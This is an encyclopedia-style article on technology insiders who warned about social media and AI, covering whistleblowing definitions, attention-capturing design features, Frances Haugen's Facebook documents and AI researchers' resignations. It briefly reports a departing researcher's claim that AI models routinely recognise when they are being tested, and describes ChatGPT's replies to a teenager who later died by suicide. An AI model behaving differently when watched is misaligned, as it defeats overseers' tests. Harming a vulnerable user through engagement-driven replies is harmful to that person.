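# Technology insiders who warned the public, from social media to AI

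## What counts as an insider warning

Since the early 2010s, people who built, ran, studied or funded the products of large technology companies have warned the public that those products do harm. Early warnings mostly concerned social media and smartphones. They described feeds that hold people's attention for longer than they would like, spread false stories or damage teenagers' mental health. In the 2020s the warnings turned to artificial intelligence, with feared harms ranging from manipulative chatbots to human extinction. Some insiders handed over thousands of pages of internal documents, while others gave an interview or posted a resignation letter and had only their own experience as evidence.

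Chris Wetherell led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009. Until then, to share a post, users had to copy it into a new window by hand and type "RT" and the original author's name. The button reduced this to a tap. In 2019 Wetherell told BuzzFeed News that he regretted it, because the copying had at least made people look at what they were sharing. He had seen the problem in 2014 while watching Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. The blogger Andy Baio counted 316,669 Gamergate tweets over 72 hours, and about 69% of them were retweets. Wetherell did not accuse Twitter of breaking any rule, but he said people at the company had asked only two or three times what users would share with the button.

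Jacob Coxon's warning was about systems that nobody had built yet, whereas Wetherell regretted a feature that people had been using for ten years. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left Anthropic with a post on X, which Fortune (2026) dates to 8 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly." He believed that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

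### Critics and whistleblowers

Both men are insider critics, meaning current or former employees, executives or close investors who publicly warn about a company's products or conduct. It is harder to say whether either is a whistleblower, an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Many insider critics disclose nothing new to outsiders.

Most researchers start from a definition by the management scholars Near and Miceli in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). They define whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies that may be able to act.

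Under this definition, the whistleblower must have belonged to the organisation, as did at least 90% of the 30 well-known whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). The whistleblower must also lack the authority to stop the practice. This excludes Jack Dorsey, who told BuzzFeed News while he was Twitter's chief executive that he too was rethinking the retweet, because he could have ordered a change.

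The practice itself has to be wrong in some way. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Near and Miceli say an organisation acts legitimately when its members and the wider society accept that it has the authority to do what it does. That acceptance can shift, as when some firms required employees to buy the company's products and the rule lost its legitimacy because employees refused to accept it. Near and Miceli say a member who only suggests improvements to something they dislike may be some other kind of dissident.

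Scholars disagree most about who has to receive the complaint. Some count only disclosures to outsiders. Near and Miceli also count complaints made through internal channels, such as a manager, a safety committee or a company hotline, partly because in 1985 nobody had enough evidence to say that internal and external complaints work differently.

Wetherell is not a whistleblower by this test, because adding a share button was an ordinary business decision and anyone with an account could see the result. Coxon is harder to classify. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) used the word "whistleblower" in its headline, but Coxon told the same outlet that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so. Near and Miceli leave the judgement of what is wrong to the person who speaks, and someone who thinks two companies are gambling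 with everyone's lives presumably finds that immoral. However, Coxon did not disclose a hidden practice.

Other definitions would include different people. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) quotes one by a scholar named Jubb that covers wrongdoing "whether actual, suspected or anticipated". That would include more AI researchers, but Jubb also requires disclosure to an outside body, which excludes anyone who complained only to a manager. The definition in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* requires the release of non-public information as a moral protest, which would exclude almost all the designers who have expressed regret about a feature in an interview.

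Journalists use the word "whistleblower" much more loosely. Fortune (2017) applied it to Justin Rosenstein and Leah Pearlman, who had worked on Facebook's Like button, and to Tristan Harris, a former Google designer, although anyone with a phone could see the tricks they described. Some writers have objected to this looser use. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) called the letter "a moral resignation" rather than a whistleblower's document. The newsletter writer sreenet (2026) argued more bluntly in *Is it Already too Late for the AI Whistleblowers?* that a whistleblower goes to Congress and testifies that a company is misleading people or covering up harm, and that Sharma had not done this.

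A practical reason to define "whistleblower" narrowly is that legal protection tends to depend on the term. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, defines whistleblower protections as safeguards for people who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing. That definition may not cover a person who reports only a worry.

Near and Miceli also insisted that whistleblowing is a process, with four decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice, and then whether to retaliate against the person who reported it, through dismissal, demotion, legal action or some other punishment. The cycle can repeat. An insider whose report to an ombudsman changes nothing may go to the press, and one who suffers retaliation may start again by reporting that.

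### Evidence and position

The label matters less than the speaker's evidence and position. Documents are the easiest evidence for others to check because the company wrote them. First-hand testimony depends on the witness's memory and honesty, though colleagues can contradict it. An expert forecast is an informed judgement about how a technology is affecting people or will affect them, and its value depends more on the speaker's reasoning than on any event the speaker saw.

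An insider's position affects what they know and what motives listeners suspect. A current employee has up-to-date knowledge and a job to lose. Someone who resigned can usually talk more freely, unless a contract forbids it, but their knowledge becomes outdated. Listeners may dismiss a fired employee's warning as "sour grapes", a reply Near and Miceli mention on their first page. An investor may have had influence with the founders without seeing the internal data.

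| | Documents | First-hand testimony | Expert forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | | Shane Jones, Microsoft (2024), on harmful output from an AI image generator | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026), on the odds of human extinction |
| Resigned | Frances Haugen, Facebook (2021), on the company's own research into harm | Chris Wetherell, Twitter (2019), on the retweet button | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic (2026), on the race to superintelligence |
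| Dismissed | Lukasz Krupski, Tesla (2023), on the safety of its cars | Sophie Zhang, Facebook (2020), on fake accounts in politics | Timnit Gebru, Google (2020), on the risks of large language models |
| Investor | | | Roger McNamee, early Facebook investor (2017), on business models that depend on advertising |

Gebru's place in the table is debatable. Google said she resigned and she said the company fired her, and the research paper at the centre of the dispute described existing harms as well as likely ones. The cell for employees with documents is probably empty because people who leak files while still employed seldom give their names. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, lists 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

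### Forecasts of harm and reports of wrongdoing

If Haugen says that Facebook's researchers reached some finding, a regulator can check her claim by asking for the study. A forecast cannot be checked this way, and two people with the same access to the same models can honestly give very different estimates of the danger.

Many warnings combine testimony with prediction, and it helps to assess them separately. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. This is testimony about colleagues, who could confirm it. Within about a day Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend), agreed publicly and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote much the same about what researchers believe. The claim about what AI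 researchers think is therefore well supported, but confirmations from inside one company can't establish whether those researchers are right.

It is also unclear how much inside knowledge goes into such numbers. Nolan points to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Most of those researchers did not work on the models Hubinger works on, yet their estimates were close to the one he gave four years later. His is more alarming because it covers only a decade, while the survey question set no deadline. Insiders can, however, report what they observe. Coxon told Axios that models recognising when they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these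 AIs", a claim that other people with access can check.

Whistleblower law often fits forecasts of harm poorly. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter by current and former AI company staff in June 2024, complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on lawbreaking, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories are not yet regulated. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, wanted a wider category. His *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* defined a "risk-related concern" as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could in the future.

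Even laws that cover danger can require more proof than a forecaster has. One US statute protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how a government might run its own programme to build very capable AI, notes that such a danger would be hard to prove when experts disagree about the nature and timing of the risks. It cites a proposal to require instead a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would protect honest forecasters even when they are mistaken, and a legislature has to decide whether to accept that.

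If a company heeds a forecast of harm and changes course, the harm may never happen, and the person who warned of it can look like a crank.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the choices open to someone who thinks an organisation is going wrong. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to improve things by complaining, arguing or protesting. In *Exit and voice* (2008), Hirschman stressed that people can do both.

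The book grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's railways. Their service stayed poor even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight, and an economist would expect competition to push them to improve. Hirschman reasoned that the customers who cared most about poor service were the first to move to the lorries. The railway lost revenue when they left, but it had the state's financial backing, so its managers felt little pressure to improve. These customers would also have complained the loudest if they had been stuck with the trains, so once they left, the managers faced less pressure from complaints too.

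A frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose models, could end up like the railway. If it can easily replace the worried researchers who resign, their departure does it little harm and removes the people most likely to object in meetings.

Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit. A loyal member stays after others would have left, and may use the time to argue. Hirschman thought voice is most effective when managers know the speaker could still leave, so loyalty helps when it makes leaving painful but still possible.

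He also saw that people can leave an organization and still be affected by it. Parents who move a child to a private school still live in a town that the public schools shape. Similarly, a researcher who quits over the risk of extinction is still just as exposed to it, and so has a reason to keep objecting from outside. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. Coxon combined voice with exit, while Hubinger used voice and kept his job.

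### Earlier warnings

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' sentences into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it. His own secretary, who knew what it was, asked him to leave the room while she typed. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do some jobs, such as a judge's, even if they become able to, because the work requires human understanding. He was criticising his field and had no employer's secrets to reveal.

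Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from older dangerous technologies because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He proposed that humanity give up some lines of research. The essay was purely a forecast by a senior insider, who stayed at Sun until 2003.

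Critics more often compare technology companies to tobacco companies. Facebook and Google say that they give users what they want. Rough Type's *What they have wrought* quotes McNamee's answer that "the same can be said about tobacco companies and drug dealers". The insider in that comparison is Jeffrey Wigand, head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson until the company dismissed him in 1993. Wigand said under oath, and then on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, that the company used chemistry to strengthen the effect of nicotine and that its chief executive had misled Congress about addiction. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, a contract forbidding him to reveal company information, and CBS delayed the interview for months because it feared a lawsuit, then showed it in February 1996.

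The comparison with Wigand suits some insiders much better than others. Doctors had established decades earlier that cigarettes kill, and Wigand disclosed what his company knew and did. Haugen's documents were at least the same sort of evidence, but Coxon's warning is much closer to Joy's.

### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

Any short list leaves out most cases. AIWI's search found more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety or large technology companies. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from frontier AI companies since 2023.

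- February 2013: Tristan Harris circulates a presentation inside Google asking colleagues to respect users' attention.
- October 2017: Rosenstein, Pearlman, Harris and McNamee criticise the products they worked on or funded, in The Guardian's *'Our minds can be hijacked'* (2017).
- November 2017: Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, says that its creators knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology.
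- April 2018: Thousands of Google employees sign a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.
- August 2018: Jack Poulson resigns from Google over its plans for a censored search engine in China.
- July 2019: Chris Wetherell says that he regrets the retweet button.
- September 2020: A memo by Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook had dismissed, reaches the press.
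- December 2020: Timnit Gebru loses her post at Google in a dispute over a paper on large language models.
- October 2021: Frances Haugen testifies to the US Senate about Facebook's internal research.
- August 2022: The press publishes a complaint by Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, about the company's defences.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google to speak freely about the risks of AI.
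- May 2023: The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reports on internal Tesla files that Lukasz Krupski had supplied.
- November 2023: Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testifies to the Senate about harm to teenagers on Instagram.
- March 2024: Shane Jones takes his concerns about Microsoft's image generator to the US Federal Trade Commission.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI, and Leike writes that safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products".
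- June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sign the "right to warn" letter, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.
- March 2025: Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, publishes the memoir *Careless People*.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT, with an essay accusing it of repeating Facebook's mistakes, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported.
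- July 2026: Employees across the frontier AI companies (more than 1,100 by Lichtenberg's count, more than 1,300 by Nolan's) call for tools to slow AI development deliberately.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic.

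## Former designers and executives who criticised social media

### From a slide deck to the Center for Humane Technology

Tristan Harris joined Google in 2011, when it bought his start-up, Apture. Apture's software let people highlight a phrase on a website and read more about it. Harris told his staff that they were helping people learn, but publishers such as *The Economist* paid for the software because it kept readers on their sites longer. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk at Stanford, Harris (2017) said that as the founder he could not admit this discrepancy. He finally admitted it at a confidential meeting of worried founders who called themselves Doubt Club.

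At Google he joined the Gmail team, where he heard a lot about making email engaging but very little about when it improves people's lives. In February 2013, burnt out and planning to leave, he sent about ten colleagues a 141-slide presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention". The next morning 150 people had it open at once, rising to 450 later in the day. By his account, people brought it up with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, in three separate meetings that day.

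*Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing* (Marsden, 2018) reproduces the text, in which Harris listed five human weaknesses that products can exploit. People misjudge how long something will take, so they agree to look at one photo and lose twenty minutes. They keep checking for unpredictable rewards, and they are afraid of missing something important. They act on impulse when nothing makes them pause, and stress makes this worse. He also explained that a company would not stop by itself because successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, so whoever stopped first would lose out.

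He wanted Google to lead in fixing the problem. By his figures, it set the notification standards on more than half of the world's mobile phones, and he thought its incentives were unusually good because a search engine makes money by answering people's questions and letting them get on with their lives. He wanted a team to set ethical design standards across the company, and phones that collected notifications into digests.

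An executive gave Harris room to study these questions, and he chose the title "design ethicist" for himself. He still had that job when *An ethical attention economy* (Harris, 2015) proposed rating technology by "Time Well Spent", much as a label certifies organic food. He left Google around the end of that year to run a campaign also called Time Well Spent. In 2018 he, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando relaunched it as the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit. Mark Zuckerberg had already adopted "time well spent" as a goal for Facebook that January, according to a speaker biography from Deutsche Telekom.

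Harris became much more pessimistic about reform from inside. In 2013 he had told his colleagues at Google that the company's incentives were "fortunate". In a written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2019, he said that he had failed there "because companies don't have the right incentive to change".

### How the features hold attention

**Intermittent rewards.** The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals press a lever most persistently when food arrives after an unpredictable number of presses. Slot machines pay out in the same way. Harris argued that inboxes and feeds work like this too, because most of what appears is dull but occasionally something is good, and people have to look to find out. He had studied persuasive design at Stanford, but he was describing products that other people had built. The comparison can hold even if nobody planned the effect, since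 email arrived unpredictably long before anyone wanted to keep people hooked on it.

Notifications bring people back to an app they had left, through a buzz, a banner or a number on an icon. Harris gave the example of a Facebook alert about a tagged photo, which seems to offer a quick look but in practice leads to a long interruption. He had some first-hand knowledge of notifications because he had sat in Gmail's design discussions. He also told PBS that Twitter's count of new notifications works like a slot machine, with a short delay that builds anticipation. He had less first-hand knowledge there because he had never worked at Twitter, and an app may pause simply because it is waiting for data.

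Loren Brichter built pull-to-refresh for Tweetie, an iPhone app for reading Twitter. In the first version, the refresh button sat above the tweets because the navigation bar had no room for it, so users had to scroll to the top, lift a finger and tap. In the second version, they dragged the list down past its top, which Brichter called "an obvious extension of a simple idea", according to MacStories' *Loren Brichter Talks About Pull-To-Refresh Patent and Design Process*. Twitter bought the app in April 2010, according to iMore's *Hall of fame*, and many other apps copied the gesture.

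Harris compares the gesture to pulling the lever of a slot machine. Brichter, who created it to save users a tap, largely accepted this account of its effect. He told The Guardian in 2017 that the gesture is addictive and that he had not been mature enough to think about this when he made it. He preferred to compare it to the "close door" button in a lift, which people like to press even if it does nothing.

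Raskin developed a version of infinite scroll in 2006 at a small software company called Humanized. The feature loads more content as the reader nears the bottom of a page, so the page never ends. In NPR's *How will two landmark social media verdicts reshape how we use this* (2026), he compared it to a wine glass that refills itself, so that people drink more because no empty glass prompts them to stop. He says he meant to help people and did not foresee what companies with an incentive to hold attention would do with the idea.

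A blog post from the time, *No more "more" pages?* (Matt, 2006), supports him only in part. It quotes Raskin's colleague Atul Varma, who disliked numbered pages because they interrupt a reader's train of thought and because the interruption "gives them the opportunity to leave the site". Keeping people on the page was therefore part of the case for infinite scroll from the start, although Humanized seems to have thought of it as a courtesy to readers. One commenter, Bob, replied the same day that a pause at the bottom can be good because it makes people think about what they are looking for. Raskin wrote in the same discussion that most of the problems people expected had not turned out to be real.

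According to the same page, Microsoft's Live.com search engine already had a similar feature, which Raskin said his team learned of after making their own, so it is hard to call him the sole inventor.

**Autoplay** starts another video when one ends, so the viewer has to act in order to stop. In 2013, about two years before YouTube made autoplay its default, Harris described people who click on one related video after another until three in the morning. He worked for YouTube's owner but not on YouTube, so he was an observer here. He and Raskin want autoplay to be off by default. In 2026 Harris guessed that this would shrink the "brainrot economy" by at least half overnight, but he gave no source for the figure.

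**Recommendation by watch time** is a form of engagement ranking, which means ordering posts or videos by how likely a user is to click, watch, comment or share. The software predicts how long a person would watch each video, shows them the ones with the longest predicted times, and adjusts its predictions based on what they do next. YouTube switched from counting clicks to counting watch time in 2012, partly because ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails.

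Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer with a doctorate in computer science, began working on YouTube's recommendations in 2010. He told VICE News that the focus on watch time made conspiracy videos more likely to be recommended. He explained to KQED that someone who becomes convinced that everybody else is lying will spend all their time on YouTube, which counts as a success for software built to maximise viewing. Such software can promote the belief that the earth is flat without anyone at the company intending it.

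Chaslot says his manager advised him against working on algorithms that would lead people out of their "filter bubbles", and that Google fired him shortly after he went ahead anyway. The Guardian reported in 2018 that the stated reason was his performance.

He is a good source on the software's goal before he left in 2013, but his knowledge is now dated. YouTube told KQED that it had since moved towards measuring viewer satisfaction. More recently, PPC Land quoted a YouTube director named Beaupré, who said "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable" and described surveys that separate time spent from satisfaction.

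Chaslot's inside knowledge of YouTube was dated, so he founded AlgoTransparency to gather new evidence from outside the company by tracking which videos YouTube recommends most. Its early software followed chains of recommendations without any viewing history, so it could show what YouTube tended to promote but not what a typical user saw. Google disputed the method and the conclusions. Still, YouTube announced in 2019 that it would stop recommending conspiracy videos, and Tubefilter's *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube's Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* (2019) quotes him calling this "a great victory".

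### Executives and investors

Brichter and Raskin said they had not foreseen what their features would do, but Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said he had. At an Axios event in November 2017, he said the people building the first social apps had asked how to consume as much of users' time and attention as possible. Each like or comment, he said, gave users a little hit of dopamine, which encouraged them to post more and so get more likes. Parker called this a "social-validation feedback loop" and said that he, Zuckerberg and Instagram's co-founder Kevin Systrom had understood it consciously and had done it anyway.

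Parker's account is much stronger evidence of intent than a comparison with slot machines, because he was present and was accusing himself. However, he stopped being Facebook's president in 2005, and the Like button only appeared in 2009. Justin Rosenstein, who helped build the button, remembered wanting to make it easy to send people small bits of positivity. Both men may be right, as engineers and executives can want the same feature for different reasons.

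Chamath Palihapitiya, who ran user growth at Facebook until 2011, spoke at Stanford's business school a few days after Parker. He said he felt "tremendous guilt" and that "short-term, dopamine-driven feedback loops" were destroying how society works. He also said that he and his colleagues had known, deep down, that something bad could happen. When reporters noticed the talk in December, Facebook replied that he had left more than six years earlier, when it was a very different company. Within days Palihapitiya softened his position, writing on Facebook that he had not meant to criticise one company, that he believed Facebook was a force for good, and that people had abused social media in ways its architects never imagined. That last claim is hard to reconcile with his Stanford remark about what he and his colleagues had known.

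Roger McNamee invested early in Facebook and, in 2006, advised Zuckerberg not to sell it for a billion dollars. Shortly before the 2016 US election, he wrote to Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, about people using Facebook to do harm. They replied politely but treated his examples as isolated. He contacted Harris after seeing him on *60 Minutes* in April 2017, and the two began to campaign together. McNamee published his book *Zucked* in 2019. He knew the founders but had not seen the company's data, so he based his argument mostly on public events and the incentives of an advertising business.

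Chris Hughes, one of Facebook's co-founders, argued in a *New York Times* essay in May 2019 that Zuckerberg had too much power, because he controlled the company's voting shares and the company had bought its rivals Instagram and WhatsApp. Hughes wanted the government to undo both purchases and create an agency to regulate technology companies. Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, replied in the same newspaper that successful companies should be held accountable, but that breaking up Facebook would not achieve this. Hughes had left in 2007, and readers could judge most of his case for themselves because the share structure and the acquisitions were public. His history with Zuckerberg mainly brought the argument a larger audience. It also exposed him, like Parker, to the charge that early Facebook people had expressed regret only after the company made them rich.

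### *The Social Dilemma*

Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, directed by Jeff Orlowski, in September 2020. It features Harris, Raskin, Chaslot, McNamee and Rosenstein, along with other former employees and several academics. Between the interviews, actors play a family whose teenage son is drawn into extremist politics through his phone. One actor plays three versions of the software, which watch the boy from a control room and choose what to show him next.

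The film mainly claims that social media companies sell advertisers the ability to change people's behaviour, that their software learns how to keep each person looking, and that this has contributed to teenage depression, political polarisation and the spread of lies. The former employees speak with authority about the first two claims. For the third, the film relies on academics, graphs and the invented family. The control room also suggests that the software understands the boy and wants to manipulate him, whereas the real software ranks posts by how it predicts users will behave. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims about its own technology.

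Facebook published a point-by-point reply in October 2020, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong*. It objected that the film featured no current employees and no experts who disagreed. It denied building its products to be addictive, citing a 2018 change to its News Feed that had cut time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. It also said that most of what people see on Facebook is neither political nor polarising, that its algorithms are no more sinister than those of a dating app or Netflix, and that it had improved its defences since the 2016 election.

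The 50 million hours are fair evidence that Facebook does sometimes give up some of its users' time. But Facebook had more than two billion users, so the reduction comes to about two minutes a day per daily user. An average across all users can't rule out serious polarising effects on a small group. Facebook chose which figures to publish, and outsiders couldn't check them against the rest of its data.

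### What a designer can testify to

In February 2026, New Mexico called Raskin as a fact witness in its Santa Fe trial against Meta, Facebook's parent company, which it accused of failing to protect children. A fact witness may describe what he did and saw but not give expert opinions. In *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal*, a March 2026 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, Raskin told Harris that he could explain how infinite scroll works, but Meta's lawyers objected whenever he moved on to what incentives do to companies. A white-noise machine then came on so that the jury could not hear the argument at the judge's bench. He said this happened every three or four minutes.

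A designer can describe what a feature does, what its makers discussed, and which metric the company rewarded employees for raising. Raskin also reported slipping away from dinner to scroll, although he knew exactly how the feature worked. Swift (2026) noted that he mostly avoided the word "addiction" on the stand but used it freely with NPR a month later. Raskin's experience is evidence that a person can feel the pull even when they understand the mechanism, but it doesn't show how many people feel it as strongly or whether it makes them ill. Answering those questions requires comparing large numbers of users, and the results of such studies are much more disputed than the design logic.

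Masters of Scale's *I regret it* reports Raskin's estimate that scrolling wastes half a million human lifetimes every month. If a lifetime is 80 years, that is about 350 billion hours, or some 70 hours a month for each of roughly five billion social media users, which is close to common estimates of all the time people spend on social media. Raskin therefore seems to count every hour as wasted, including hours spent talking to friends, and to attribute all of them to scrolling.

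Harris's 2019 statement to the Senate has a similar weakness. He went from discussing features he understood professionally to citing a 170% rise in severe depressive symptoms among teenage girls between 2010 and 2017, but he had no inside knowledge of its cause. At the same hearing, Maggie Stanphill, a director of user experience at Google, described the company's efforts to improve its users' "digital wellbeing" (*Testimony of Maggie Stanphill*, 2019).

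The New Mexico jury found against Meta and awarded $375 million. The same week, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million in damages. Both companies said they would appeal. According to NPR, they argue that no clinical diagnosis of social media addiction exists and that nobody can trace a person's mental health to a single app. Raskin credited the New Mexico verdict mostly to internal memos and emails that showed what executives had known.

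After the verdicts, Harris told listeners that he and Raskin had laid out the incentives in 2013 and that "all of this was predicted". The 2013 presentation predicts an arms race for attention and mentions lost sleep, stress and children who cannot focus. It does not mention adults using the platforms to find and groom children, which was central to the New Mexico case.

### The turn to AI

Harris had been comparing social media to dangerous AI for years. In his 2017 Stanford talk he described the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that wrecks the world because its only goal is to make paperclips. He said this had "basically already happened", because companies had programmed their software to capture attention and could not switch it off without destroying their own business.

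In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Harris and Raskin gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". They presented social media as humanity's first contact with AI and chatbots as the second. They repeated their earlier argument that each company releases products faster than it would like because its rivals will, and that good intentions make little difference. But they now warned of a much larger danger, which included human extinction. They told the audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction through a failure to control AI. This figure came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which fewer than 200 people had answered that question.

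Neither man has built AI models of this kind, although Harris used to work at Google, which now builds them. When they criticised social media, they could describe products and companies they had known from the inside, but on AI they are campaigners drawing an analogy with their old industry. Their account of competitive pressure may still be right, and people with direct knowledge have said similar things. Zoë Hitzig, who had worked at OpenAI, accused it of repeating Facebook's mistakes.

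The claim closest to their earlier work is that the race for attention has become a "race to intimacy". Raskin told NPR that companies have a strong incentive to make their chatbot the most important relationship in someone's life, because time spent with friends is time away from the product. His example was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and whose parents sued OpenAI with help from the Center. Raskin said nobody at OpenAI had wanted the chatbot to answer Raine as it did, but that its answers were an obvious consequence of training AI for engagement. He had no first-hand knowledge of what OpenAI trained the model to do. The company has denied responsibility for the death.

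In a TED talk in April 2025, Harris made an argument unlike anything in his 2013 presentation. He described two bad outcomes of powerful AI. In one, everybody has it and nobody can prevent its misuse. In the other, a few companies or governments control both the technology and everyone else. He called for a "narrow path" between them, with power matched by responsibility. Later in 2025, he warned on *Real Time with Bill Maher* about AI that people cannot control, and discussed AI's threat to jobs on *The Daily Show*.

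Raskin has continued to testify about scrolling. In Tennessee's trial against Meta, he said he had broken his scrolling habit with a short time delay that took "less than 10 lines of code", according to Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told*. He wants courts to make Meta add a similar delay to its apps, and to shorten it as the company's conduct improves.

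## Warnings backed by internal documents

Frances Haugen left Facebook in May 2021 with photographs of its internal research. Duke Today's *Facebook Whistleblower to Students* (2023) puts the collection at 22,000 pages. Few of the designers who criticised social media had such evidence of what their companies had later learned about its effects. Haugen told the students that many people had been raising the alarm for ten years, but that she "was able to validate it".

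### What Haugen could see

Haugen had worked on ranking and recommendation software at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. She had lost a friendship over online conspiracy theories, so when Facebook recruited her in 2019, she took the job on condition that she could fight misinformation. She joined the Civic Integrity team, which dealt with risks to elections, and later moved to counter-espionage.

Frances Haugen needed no special clearance for most of the documents she copied. Facebook's employees posted their research on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook, and argued about it in the comments. Her lawyers said that a large share of the staff could open the same documents, according to The Washington Post's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021).

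Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity after the 2020 US election and moved its work to other units. Haugen concluded that the company would not change without outside pressure, and on the same day she contacted Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had approached her. She trusted him partly because she had read his work on Facebook in India.

Frances Haugen photographed internal Facebook documents on her screen with her phone, because downloads and screenshots were more likely to arouse suspicion. She and Wall Street Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz described the rest of the process on stage a year later, and Hendrix (2022) transcribed their conversation in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*. Haugen had moved to Puerto Rico for her health, then learned that Facebook did not let staff live there and that she would have to come back or resign.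 She spent her last three weeks at the company searching for material far outside her own job, while Horwitz sat with her and asked questions. Although she had never worked on Instagram, she opened a 2014 presentation that its leaders had made to Mark Zuckerberg. She expected every morning to get caught.

Horwitz said he never asked Haugen for a particular document, but he agreed that he was pushing her. His sense of what mattered to the public therefore shaped which documents she collected.

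### From the *Journal* to the Senate

The *Journal* began its series, "The Facebook Files", on 13 September 2021 without naming her. That month, her lawyers at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

The SEC can punish a listed company for misleading its investors but does not decide whether a product is safe, so the lawyers paired Facebook's public statements with internal research that seemed to contradict them. This approach had a precedent in 2019, when Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle charges that it had told investors its users' data might be misused even though it knew this had already happened.

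CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* set out the complaints beside the company's replies.

| Subject | Internal finding | Facebook's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Facebook acted on about 2% of it by one estimate, and deleted less than 5% by another | Its prevalence was 0.05%, about half the level of three quarters earlier |
| Recommendations | New test accounts followed official conservative pages, and within two days Facebook was recommending conspiracy pages to them | Facebook had banned hundreds of militarised movements and removed tens of thousands of pages promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory |
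| Teenagers | 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse | On 11 of 12 problems, girls who struggled with them said Instagram made them better rather than worse |
| Forced domestic work | Traffickers used Facebook's apps to recruit and exploit people | Facebook had policies against sex trafficking |
| Famous users | A programme called XCheck shielded them from most enforcement | XCheck added a step so that staff could enforce the rules accurately |

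The two sides' figures for hate speech can both be right. Facebook's 0.05% is hate speech as a share of everything people view, while the complaint's figures are the share of hate speech that Facebook acts on. At 0.05%, someone who sees 2,000 posts a week would still see one hateful post on average. Haugen objected that the company published only the measure that made it look better.

Her lawyer, John Tye, said five state attorneys general had also received documents (NPR, 2021). The SEC would not tell CBS whether it was investigating.

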